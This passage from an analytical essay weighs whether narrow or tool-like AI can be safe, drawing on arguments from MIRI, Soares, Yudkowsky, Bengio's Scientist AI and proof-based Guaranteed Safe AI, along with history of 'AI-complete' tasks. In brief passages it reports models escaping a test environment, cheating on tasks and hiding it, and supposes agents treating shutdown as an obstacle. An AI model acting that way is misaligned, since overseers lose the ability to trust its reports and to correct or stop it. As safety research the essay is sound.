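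Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents. He expects the pressure towards agents to remain, and he is probably right, but a government can resist it. He is therefore forecasting what people will do if left alone, which is what Aguirre wants to prevent.

It also doesn't address generality. Gwern quotes an economic argument for breadth from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for people to write special software for each one. By the time they finished, some tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's development services would remove much of the cost of writing special software, but only by making the development process itself general.

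### When the best plan includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. He gives the argument in a short post, *Tools want to become agents*:

1. A user asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources the user controls.
2. The tool is one of those resources and, if it is clever enough, an exceptionally effective one.
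3. The tool would contribute more by pursuing the goal itself than by writing a plan for other people.
4. Therefore, for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

The tool only has to score plans accurately. It doesn't have to want anything, despite the title. The plan doesn't have to mention an agent either. It could create one as a side effect of a complicated scheme, or it could lead people to consult the tool about everything and always follow its advice.

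Armstrong's argument is about agency and assumes generality. A route planner would be no use to a hospital manager even as an agent, so it can't be the best resource for almost any goal. A planner also cannot recommend itself if its model of the world leaves out its own software, and one commenter observed that such a planner might just as easily propose something that destroyed it. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore a problem for Karnofsky's tool-AGI but hardly applies to a narrow planner.

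Another commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create agents that carry on. Armstrong answered that a program can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop as instructed. That seems right, although a user can reject the plan if it is simple enough to understand.

Whether real planning systems would score such plans highly is an empirical question. Armstrong said the main issue was how far a toy example carries over to the world, and that settling it would be a much longer project. People already turn language models into agents without waiting for such advice, because agents are useful, as Gwern's economic argument predicts.

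### Medicine and the larger world

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more directly concerned with breadth. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that a system cannot keep improving at a subject such as medicine and remain confined to it:

1. Some problems in medicine benefit from general intelligence.
2. Medical facts are the product of a larger world, so a system can't get arbitrarily good at medicine without reasoning about that world.
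3. Large research projects run into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a system that completes them has to keep returning to its goal whatever gets in the way.
4. Therefore a system that keeps getting better at medical research will in the end be both general and an agent.

The first two premises concern generality and come from MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, published in 2025. The third concerns agency, and Soares defends it elsewhere.

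The note considers an imaginary international centre with the world's only permit to develop advanced AI, unlimited time, and orders to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI advises such a centre to shut down, but declines to call the project impossible. It accepts that some systems are too weak and narrow to be a threat, and names GPT-3 as one that is not smart enough to kill anyone. It also thinks that somebody might get valuable science out of systems weak enough to be safe.

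MIRI describes how it might try to build a narrow medical AI. A weak AI would translate the facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second system on those facts alone, not on the papers themselves, because papers refer to the outside world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. The second system would learn nothing about human psychology, programming, or how to change its own code. MIRI writes that this method might produce cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before the first warning sign of the kind that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, already showed.

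This is a remarkable concession from MIRI, which expects general AI to kill everyone, but its qualifications are just as important. MIRI expects that the second system would still become dangerous if it grew large enough. It calls the project extremely dangerous, doesn't expect the idea to work in practice, and would trust no more than about ten people to run it. It also doesn't want governments to put those people in charge.

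MIRI thinks every new piece of knowledge makes an AI system more dangerous, and that programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory do so faster than medicine. A medical AI would still need fairly general abilities to predict and steer events, so MIRI expects it to have general-purpose machinery from the start and hopes only to limit what the system applies that machinery to. Nobody knows how capable such a system could become before it worked out for itself the subjects it hadn't been taught. An experiment could begin to answer this, but MIRI would prefer that nobody run it.

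People who work on medicine dispute how much general intelligence it needs. David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2026) that protein structure prediction covers perhaps one thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. He expects progress to come from building more and more models for narrow prediction problems, because biology doesn't follow rules the way language does. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, a 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold research back more than a shortage of intelligence does.

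If Javorsky is right, a general system would help less than its supporters hope, and we would lose less by using narrow tools instead. Ricks's figure is a rough impression and can support either side. A thousand kinds of problem could mean a thousand narrow models, but, as with Drexler's services, people or a broader system would have to do a great deal of coordination. MIRI's argument is strongest against a system that is supposed to do the whole job.

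### Staying on target

Soares makes the case for agency in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023). He defines "wanting" purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

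Long real-world projects are full of surprises. If a laboratory's cell line turns out to be contaminated, for example, a system can finish the project only if it notices the problem, understands it, finds a way round it and keeps pursuing the original goal. Soares describes the connection between this ability and wanting as almost a tautology.

Persistence alone doesn't produce breadth. The chess program can pursue checkmate relentlessly and still be narrow because chess never presents it with a new kind of obstacle. A system needs generality when the obstacles vary. One that could deal with contaminated cells, a delayed permit and a bankrupt supplier would need to understand much more than biology.

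Soares also claims, though he says he argues for this less fully, that a system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented birth control. A system that has an unintended goal and is good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

A critical review posted below the essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but disputes that disaster follows. A system could want to finish a task and also want, more strongly, to act with integrity. Its persistence might not extend to resisting its operators. People can also decline to build systems that complete long projects alone. They could instead ask a question-answering system for a plan, carry out the first steps, report the contamination and ask again, so that the people keep the project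 on course. This would be slower, and the system would still need to know enough to give good advice about every obstacle, so the review answers the argument about agency much better than the one about breadth.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky write that AI systems already tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid the cheating. These cases show that developers can't get obedient tools just by wanting them. They are weaker evidence that capability alone produces agency because, as Soares and Yudkowsky also say, the companies are deliberately training their models to be agents. Separating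 the effect of capability from the effect of that training would require a comparison with an equally capable system that nobody had trained to be an agent.

A separate argument concerns the breadth of the underlying skills. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI, published on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. He argues that the methods a training process finds most easily also solve problems that developers would rather leave unsolved. This is true of the cars because colour makes no difference to driving, whereas skill at Go doesn't enable a program to drive. Biology and the manipulation of people lie somewhere between these cases. The car example doesn't show where, but experiments on how networks acquire neighbouring skills can narrow the range.

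### A task both safe and decisive

Even if MIRI's medical project succeeded and its system stayed narrow, Yudkowsky would not count that as a solution, because another developer could build a dangerous AGI six months later. In the same list, he asks for a "pivotal" use of AI, one that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His deliberately exaggerated example is a system that burns all the world's advanced computer chips. He claims that any system able to carry out a pivotal use would be capable enough to be dangerous.

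He notes that a sponge is safe but does nothing to stop the next laboratory. If a task were easy enough for a weak system, he reasons, people could probably do it already. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. So they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and such a system is safe only if its builders have successfully designed it to be.

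The claim is about power, and it applies to narrow AI only if narrow systems have to be weak. Stockfish is narrow, yet it plays chess far better than any human. A system could in principle be superhuman at one branch of engineering and poor at everything else, and its designs might change the strategic situation. Yudkowsky would presumably answer with his example of the red and blue cars, in which case the strategic claim depends on how far skills spread from one task to others.

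His evidence is that nobody has named a weak pivotal use after years of looking, which gives his claim some support but does not prove it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but says they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also questions whether a single act by an aligned AI is the only protection against an unaligned one.

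A political route would also change the standard that narrow AI has to meet. MIRI now calls for an international moratorium, which would leave governments to stop other developers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. If governments enforced such a halt, a narrow medical system would have to be good at medicine but would not have to stop other developers.

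### A threshold for original work

MIRI's note allows for systems that are somewhat general. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), denies that there is anything in between:

1. General intelligence is a single mechanism for forming and using new abstractions, and a system either has it or doesn't.
2. Original intellectual work requires new abstractions.
3. The mechanism works in any domain, and every use of it aims at some objective.
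4. Therefore a system that does original work is general and goal-directed, and a system below the threshold is useless for such work.

Ruthenis deliberately treats generality and agency as two descriptions of one algorithm. On this view, nobody can build an AI that is superhuman only at mathematics, because the branches of mathematics differ so much that a system able to invent a new one could also invent deception.

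The first premise rests partly on an analogy with computers. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A set that falls just short of this can't carry out some computations, however much memory it has. Ruthenis thinks human thought is similarly universal, because people can learn to reason about atoms, markets and the plots of novels, which all follow different rules.

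If someone tells a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word before. Ruthenis suggests that the model already has a procedure for variables and puts the new word into an empty slot. On this account, a model with enough procedures, arranged from the concrete to the very abstract, could do nearly anything people already know how to do and still be unable to develop a procedure of its own.

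A reply in the comments uses the analogy with computers against the argument. The threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that some extremely simple systems pass it. If thought is similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold, and everything since has been improvement beyond it. The same commenter notes that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each needed a core of general intelligence, but engineers were able to break each of them into parts. Ruthenis answered that without a threshold, animals would have more varied kinds of intelligence, and people would watch octopuses succeed by methods no human could follow. The absence of such cases is some evidence that human understanding is very broad, but it doesn't show that the breadth arrived all at once.

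Ruthenis also makes the premise of a threshold hard to test. It is an empirical claim, but almost any result short of catastrophe is compatible with it. A system that acquired the mechanism might at first use it so little that it behaved like its predecessors, as modern humans lived by hunting and gathering for thousands of years before they built cities. A model might play an unfamiliar game well only because the game resembles others it has learned. Inventing a whole new science would settle the matter, but Ruthenis thinks a system that could do so would be too powerful to control.

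The second premise is easier to examine and looks too strong. A program that searches ten million molecules and finds a new antibiotic has produced something original without inventing a concept. AlphaFold's predictions were new to the biologists who used them. Ruthenis could reply that people had supplied the important abstractions by deciding what to search for, but defenders of tools want that division of labour.

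The strict version, in which the system supplies the new idea itself, is a better test. Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs and that their ideas felt stale, but this may no longer be true of the best models. If a model does produce an original idea in mathematics, Ruthenis has to say either that it has crossed the threshold or that original work doesn't require crossing it. If it has crossed the threshold, then a general intelligence can exist for some time without taking over. The argument against narrow systems fails if original work doesn't require crossing it.

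## The case for broad knowledge within proven limits

Some researchers accept that the most capable systems will know about many things, and look for safety in other limits. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors give a scientific reason why leading AI systems are generalists. Learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many domains, because knowledge of one lets them reason by analogy in another. If so, designers who want capability should allow breadth and instead limit the actions a system may take, the goals it can have, the subjects it learns or the way it reasons, depending on the proposal.

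### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals that limit an AI system's actions using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI system itself can be a black box.

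The world model is needed because people usually care about outcomes in the world. Someone can prove that a program returns a correct divisor without describing anything outside the program, but an electricity company wants to prove that its customers will keep getting power, which requires a description of the grid.

Consider a simplified power grid that runs at 50 hertz. The specification is that if any one power station suddenly fails, the frequency must never drop below 49.5 hertz. According to the world model, the frequency then falls each second by

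50 × *S* / (2*E*) hertz,

where *S* is the shortage of power in megawatts and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators, here 100,000 megawatt-seconds. The model also contains some cautious assumptions. The frequency may be as low as 49.8 hertz when the station fails, customers may switch on up to 100 megawatts of extra equipment, and batteries may take a full second to cover the shortage.

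A neural network that nobody can interpret controls the grid. To save fuel, it proposes running the largest station at 1,400 megawatts. The verifier finds the worst case the model allows, a shortage of 1,500 megawatts. The frequency would then fall by 0.375 hertz, to 49.425 hertz, in the second before the batteries take over. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as a counterexample.

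The controller then proposes running the station at 1,000 megawatts and spreading the rest over smaller ones. The worst shortage is now 1,100 megawatts, and the frequency falls by 0.275 hertz to 49.525. Every other case in the model is milder, so this one calculation proves the proposal meets the specification. The verifier accepts it, and the stations change their output.

A real grid has too many interacting parts to check with one line of arithmetic. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for a British research programme, proposes using a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. An example is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If the number is negative in every permitted starting state, positive in every dangerous state, and never rises as the grid runs, the grid can't reach a dangerous state from a permitted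 starting state. An AI system can search for such a function by any method, because a small trusted program checks the result. Ammann also describes systems with a backup controller and a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming observations. The backup could take over if no proof arrived in time or the grid stopped behaving as the model predicts.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proven policy will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid that needs a new plan every half hour goes through 17,520 steps a year. If ε is only one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the whole year is about 84%.

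Specifications are also much easier to write for some jobs than for others. Engineers routinely write them for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice that covers everything a chatbot might be asked, and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it.

### Programs from an untrusted author

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use proof to control AGI itself. They would require even an inscrutable AI system to supply a safety proof with any action it recommends. The same requirement can apply to programs. The AI system writes a program and a proof that the program has some required property, and people run the program only if a simple checker confirms every step of the proof.

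Suppose a hospital wants software for a pump that delivers a painkiller, and it requires proof that no sequence of button presses can make the pump deliver more than 5 millilitres in an hour. If a malicious AI system wrote the software and hid an instruction to deliver 50 millilitres on a certain date, the required property would be false. No valid proof of it could exist, so a sound checker would reject any proof the system submitted. The hospital doesn't need to know the system's motives or how much it knows about medicine.

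This protects the hospital only against the harm it specified. The program could keep to the dose limit and still send patients' records to a stranger. The proof also depends on assumptions about the pump, such as how much liquid one turn of the motor delivers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. That worry seems remote for a pump, but less so for a system that might discover new physics.

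### A scientist without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI proposal limits goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances and no goals.

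One part of it, the world model, proposes theories that would explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities. If *D* is the data and *T* is a theory, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X* is

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) P(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

where the sum runs over all the theories. A theory's weight, P(*T* | *D*), rises with how well it predicts the data and halves with every extra bit needed to state it. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum.

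Suppose a chemist asks whether a new solvent will injure workers. The risk is 1% under one theory, which has a weight of 70%, and 40% under another, which has a weight of 30%. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 1%.

Human writing reflects its writers' goals, and a system that learned to imitate it might adopt some of them. Scientist AI is therefore meant to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately the probability that the sentence is true. If the data includes a politician's threat, for instance, the system is meant to explain the threat rather than imitate it.

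It is also supposed to have no reason to influence people. It learns from a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its training score by causing a bank to fail, as a tool rewarded for accurate forecasts might. It keeps no memory between questions, and users can ask for the probability that the bank will fail if nobody ever sees the forecast.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this reasoning into a formal argument. They call a training process consequence-invariant if it never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. For such a process they derive a bound:

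P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Among randomly initialised predictors with the same score on the training objective, some share may be dangerous. *R* is the largest such share at any score, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

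The inequality follows from its assumptions, but nobody has measured *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that *C* is small because training gives no reward for harm. Someone who thinks planning helps a system predict well could accept the inequality and still expect *R* to be large among the best predictors. The argument also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of it.

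### Whether choosing experiments is a goal

A scientist also has to decide what to find out next, and Gwern counts this decision as a kind of agency. In Bengio's design, the system estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories of a disease are equally likely, for example, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is right. A blood test that comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other would remove about 0.53 bits on average, while a test equally likely to be positive under both would remove none. A separate network then suggests experiments, favouring the informative ones, and people decide whether to carry them out.

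This looks like a preference for information. A system that pursued information without limit might recommend infecting people to resolve a disputed question, or tamper with an instrument to make its readings more informative.

Bengio and his co-authors reply that the network that suggests experiments learns from simulated ones, so it never gets a reward for changing anything in the real world. Questions to the network can exclude experiments that interfere with the AI system or its instruments. Another copy of Scientist AI checks the suggested experiments for danger.

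This is a good answer when a person reads each suggestion. It is weaker when the experiments run automatically, because each result joins the data that determine the next suggestion. The 2025 paper itself says that feeding a system's outputs and new observations back into its next question can turn it into an agent. A robotic laboratory that did this every minute would be pursuing information, even if the network inside it had no goals. The 2026 paper addresses this by putting any agency, including the goal, in separate code around the predictor. People can read and change that code, and a guardrail can block it.

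### Limits on subjects and on reasoning

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discussed "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and kept away from information about people. It might become superhuman at designing materials without learning to predict its overseers, which would make it bad at deceiving them. But like MIRI's imagined medical AI, it might work out for itself what its developers had left out.

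Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Their system could work on many subjects, but it would reason as people do, in steps people could follow, and rely as little as possible on black boxes. Its builders could then use what they know about human reasoning to predict what it can and can't do. The system couldn't make brilliant moves that no one can explain, so it might lack some of the capability that people want from AI.

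### What LawZero and ARIA have built

In June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems.

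So far the results are mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety argument specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's research page lists papers but no working Scientist AI. One of the papers reports experiments in which existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That may matter for safety, but the experiments don't test the new training method.

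LawZero has also changed its priorities. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Bengio told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that he now expected things could go wrong sooner and that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals. In particular, it wants to show that AI can be trained in another way that doesn't produce systems that cheat and hide it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, also names agentic extensions as a current research direction.

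The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has funded work on Guaranteed Safe AI since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 framework, led its Safeguarded AI programme. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Part of the budget was for teams to train specialised AI to use the programme's mathematical tools.

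ARIA abandoned that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. This is only one manager's forecast, but it counts against specialisation, because even a programme devoted to keeping AI within limits decided that it no longer needed to train specialised systems.

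Nora Ammann has since become the programme's director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In her thesis, she redirects the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools, which will help AI agents write formal models and proofs that people and small checking programs can audit. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes another project, on supply chains for medicines. These are practical uses of proof, but a verified firewall falls far short of a gatekeeper for a general AI system.

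### How general the checker has to be

How broad the world model must be depends on what the system can affect and what the specification forbids, and much less on what the system knows. If the model had to be as general as the system it checks, people would need to build one general system to control another. The grid's model contains a few equations and some ranges, and would be just as adequate if the controller also knew law, chemistry and Mandarin, because the controller can only set the output of power stations. If it could also email the staff, the model would have to cover what they might do after reading the emails.

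Human behaviour is the hard part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a highly accurate model of it would amount to AGI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do, without saying how likely each one is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The grid model treats customers this way when it allows for up to 100 megawatts of extra demand.

That works when people's possible reactions have limited effects, but it doesn't work well for a system that gives medical advice. If the model allows patients to react in any way, almost any advice could end in harm, and the verifier will reject nearly everything. To let useful advice through, the model has to exclude unlikely reactions, which requires predicting how people will react.

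Bengio and his co-authors point out that describing how a world works can be far simpler than acting well in it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while a superhuman player needs a large neural network. But a checker with only the rules can confirm that a move is legal and can't determine whether it will lose the game. Safety checks are often more like determining whether a move will lose. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that working out whether a molecule is poisonous requires a great many facts about human cells in addition to physics.

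Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a fair answer to the claim that the project is hopeless. It also suggests that a checker for such a system would need a model about as good as the system's own.

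Bengio accepts this for Scientist AI, which he and his co-authors require to be at least as capable as any system it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the trusted system is as capable as the untrusted one and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. There are two reasons they might, though neither allows the guardrail to be narrow. Other people may build agents whatever Bengio recommends, and someone will have to check them. A system that can judge a proposed plan also still needs something to propose it.

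A Scientist AI that strong would have broad competence and a general-purpose world model, so it would be close to the general tool that Karnofsky defended in 2011 and 2012. Its training method would be designed to keep goals out, but a user could put them back by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Bengio and his co-authors mention this danger and propose that another copy of the system screen such requests, with laws and treaties as further protection.

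The Scientist AI proposal also includes a role for narrow AI. Most research stays within one field, so a specialised version may often be enough. Where it isn't, a general version could generate training examples for a specialised system that knows its own science very well and nothing about hacking or persuasion. The public could then use only the specialised systems, but somebody would first have to build the general one and keep it secure.

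## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence

If a valuable task requires a general system, narrow tools will never do it. For decades, AI researchers have used the term "AI-complete" for tasks they thought needed one. Machines now do several of these tasks well, so we can check what kind of system each one required.

### A term borrowed from complexity theory

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", according to LessWrong's *AI-complete*. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 thesis on daydreaming, where he wrote that anyone who solved one AI problem could solve all the others. In 1991 it entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, with two examples, seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, these might look like separate modules, but every attempt to solve them had so far failed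 because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The Jargon File's 1996 *AI-complete* entry repeated the claim with a new date.

The original term has an exact meaning. Suppose one host has a list of which guests know each other and wants to pick ten who are all acquainted, while another host wants ten who are all strangers. A program that solves the second problem can also solve the first. The first host swaps "know" and "don't know" throughout the list and runs the program, and the ten "strangers" it finds all know each other.

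This kind of conversion is called a reduction. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions can be checked quickly and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions reduces to it in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Richard Karp published reductions for 21 NP-complete problems in 1972. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give a fast method for all of them, which anyone can check by following the reductions.

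The people who first called vision AI-complete had not shown how to convert a solution to vision into general intelligence. They knew that both were very hard and inferred that they were the same problem. This inference treats two claims as one. The first is that nobody will solve the task before somebody builds AGI, and the second is that a solution to the task could be turned into AGI without much further work. Either claim could be true without the other, and only the second resembles NP-completeness.

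### What the formal definitions prove

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a model of computation in which a machine can consult a person, whose work is counted separately from the machine's. For example, a machine might pass as human in a conversation by forwarding each message to someone who writes the reply. In a 20-message exchange, the machine forwards 20 messages if the person remembers the conversation, or 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 if it has to resend the whole history every time. Researchers can use such counts to compare how much human effort different problems need. But the person in the model is already a general intelligence, so the counts don't show whether something narrower could take the person's place.

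In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to supply the missing reductions. He imagined a function called HumanBest, which can do anything that any human mind can do. A problem *C* is then AI-complete if:

1. HumanBest can solve *C*; and
2. every problem that HumanBest can solve converts into *C* in polynomial time.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer questions as a human would. Any problem HumanBest can solve is a question with an answer, so an examiner can ask it during the test. He then reduced the test to question answering, and question answering to speech understanding, since software can read a written question aloud. Chess fails his criterion because a chessboard can't hold enough information. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so choosing one conveys about 148 bits, or fewer than 19 characters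 of ordinary text.

The reductions are valid, but the generality is built into their definitions. A machine that can answer every question as well as the best human is general by definition, but a program that fools a judge for five minutes may not be general.

A similar reduction is easy to construct for translation. Take the passage "The bank in the next sentence is a river bank if 8,051 is prime, and otherwise a place that lends money. They met at the bank." French has different words for the two kinds of bank, so a perfect translator must work out that 8,051 is not prime (it is 83 × 97) and write *banque*. Someone could replace the condition about 8,051 with any yes-or-no question, and so use a perfect translator to answer them all.

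That reduction needs a translator that never makes a mistake on any text. A human translator would fail if the question were hard enough, and so might a system that could handle everything a translation agency receives. Nobody has proved that a system able to translate, drive or see *as well as people do* could be turned into one that can do the other tasks, so the evidence has to come from engineers' attempts to build such systems.

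### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. He thought any program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. It searched about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for the game. Stockfish, a modern chess program, still relies on search, and since 2020 has also used a small neural network to judge positions. It is far stronger than Deep Blue was, yet it has none of the three marks of generality, because it plays one game, its parts are specific to that game, and people have to write or train every improvement.

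For a long time, general models were much worse at chess than narrow engines. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general-purpose language models on Google's Kaggle platform. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,200 would be expected to score about one point in 16,000 games against Carlsen at his peak of 2,882, and Carlsen would lose heavily to Stockfish. Newer models may be much stronger. A general model with access to a computer can also run Stockfish, but then the narrow engine is playing the chess.

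Broad language models played chess far worse than narrow systems did, and the gap had more to do with training than with the type of network. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers took a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. It reached grandmaster strength in fast games against humans on the website Lichess without searching ahead.

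Hofstadter's guess was reasonable, since the only strong chess players he knew of were people, who were also good at many other things. But chess turned out not to need those other abilities. Its rules fit on a page, a program can play millions of practice games, and every game has an undisputed result.

### Translation

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the classic argument that translation needs general knowledge. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A reader can tell that "pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel thought no conceivable program could work this out without something like a universal encyclopedia, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

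For decades the translation systems people used were narrow, and they got around the problem instead of solving it. Statistical translators learned from millions of human-translated sentences. If "pen" near "toy" usually corresponded to the French word for a playpen, the program could choose that word without representing the size of anything. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks, which considered the whole sentence at once and made far fewer errors. These networks could only translate text. They were good enough for hundreds of millions of people to use every day, although professionals still had to correct anything important.

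General language models then overtook dedicated translation systems. In the 2024 round of an annual translation competition, the organisers ran several general models alongside the specialised entries, and professional annotators marked the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's general assistant, was among the best systems in nine of the eleven language pairs, though the organisers noted in the title of their report that machine translation was "not solved yet". Some dedicated translation systems are now built on general models. Unbabel, for example, made Tower by further training Llama 2, a general model from Meta, to translate.

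Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong about useful translation and partly right about the best translation. Breadth wasn't necessary for most of the improvement in translation, but it helped with the rest, as Bengio's argument for generalists would predict. A company that wants the best machine translation today will probably choose a system with at least two marks of generality, breadth and general-purpose machinery, even if it uses the system only to translate.

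Work on translation, a supposedly AI-complete problem, also led towards general AI in a loose sense. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017 mainly to improve translation, and tested it on English to German and English to French. Developers later used the same design to build general models. The translation systems themselves didn't become general, and developers had to train new networks on far more varied text, for a different purpose.

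### Driving

Elon Musk said in 2022 that self-driving cars required a solution to "real-world AI". Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard*, published the same year, took its title from an online exchange about self-driving. The musician Grimes had dismissed a difficulty, and a pseudonymous engineer, roon, replied that perfect visual reasoning is "AGI hard". Driving seems a plausible example of a task that needs general intelligence because a driver may encounter anything that can turn up in a street, including a police officer's hand signals, a mattress, or a child chasing a ball.

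Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in more than ten American cities. Waymo, the largest operator, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, it counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185, compared with about 1,025 expected from human drivers.

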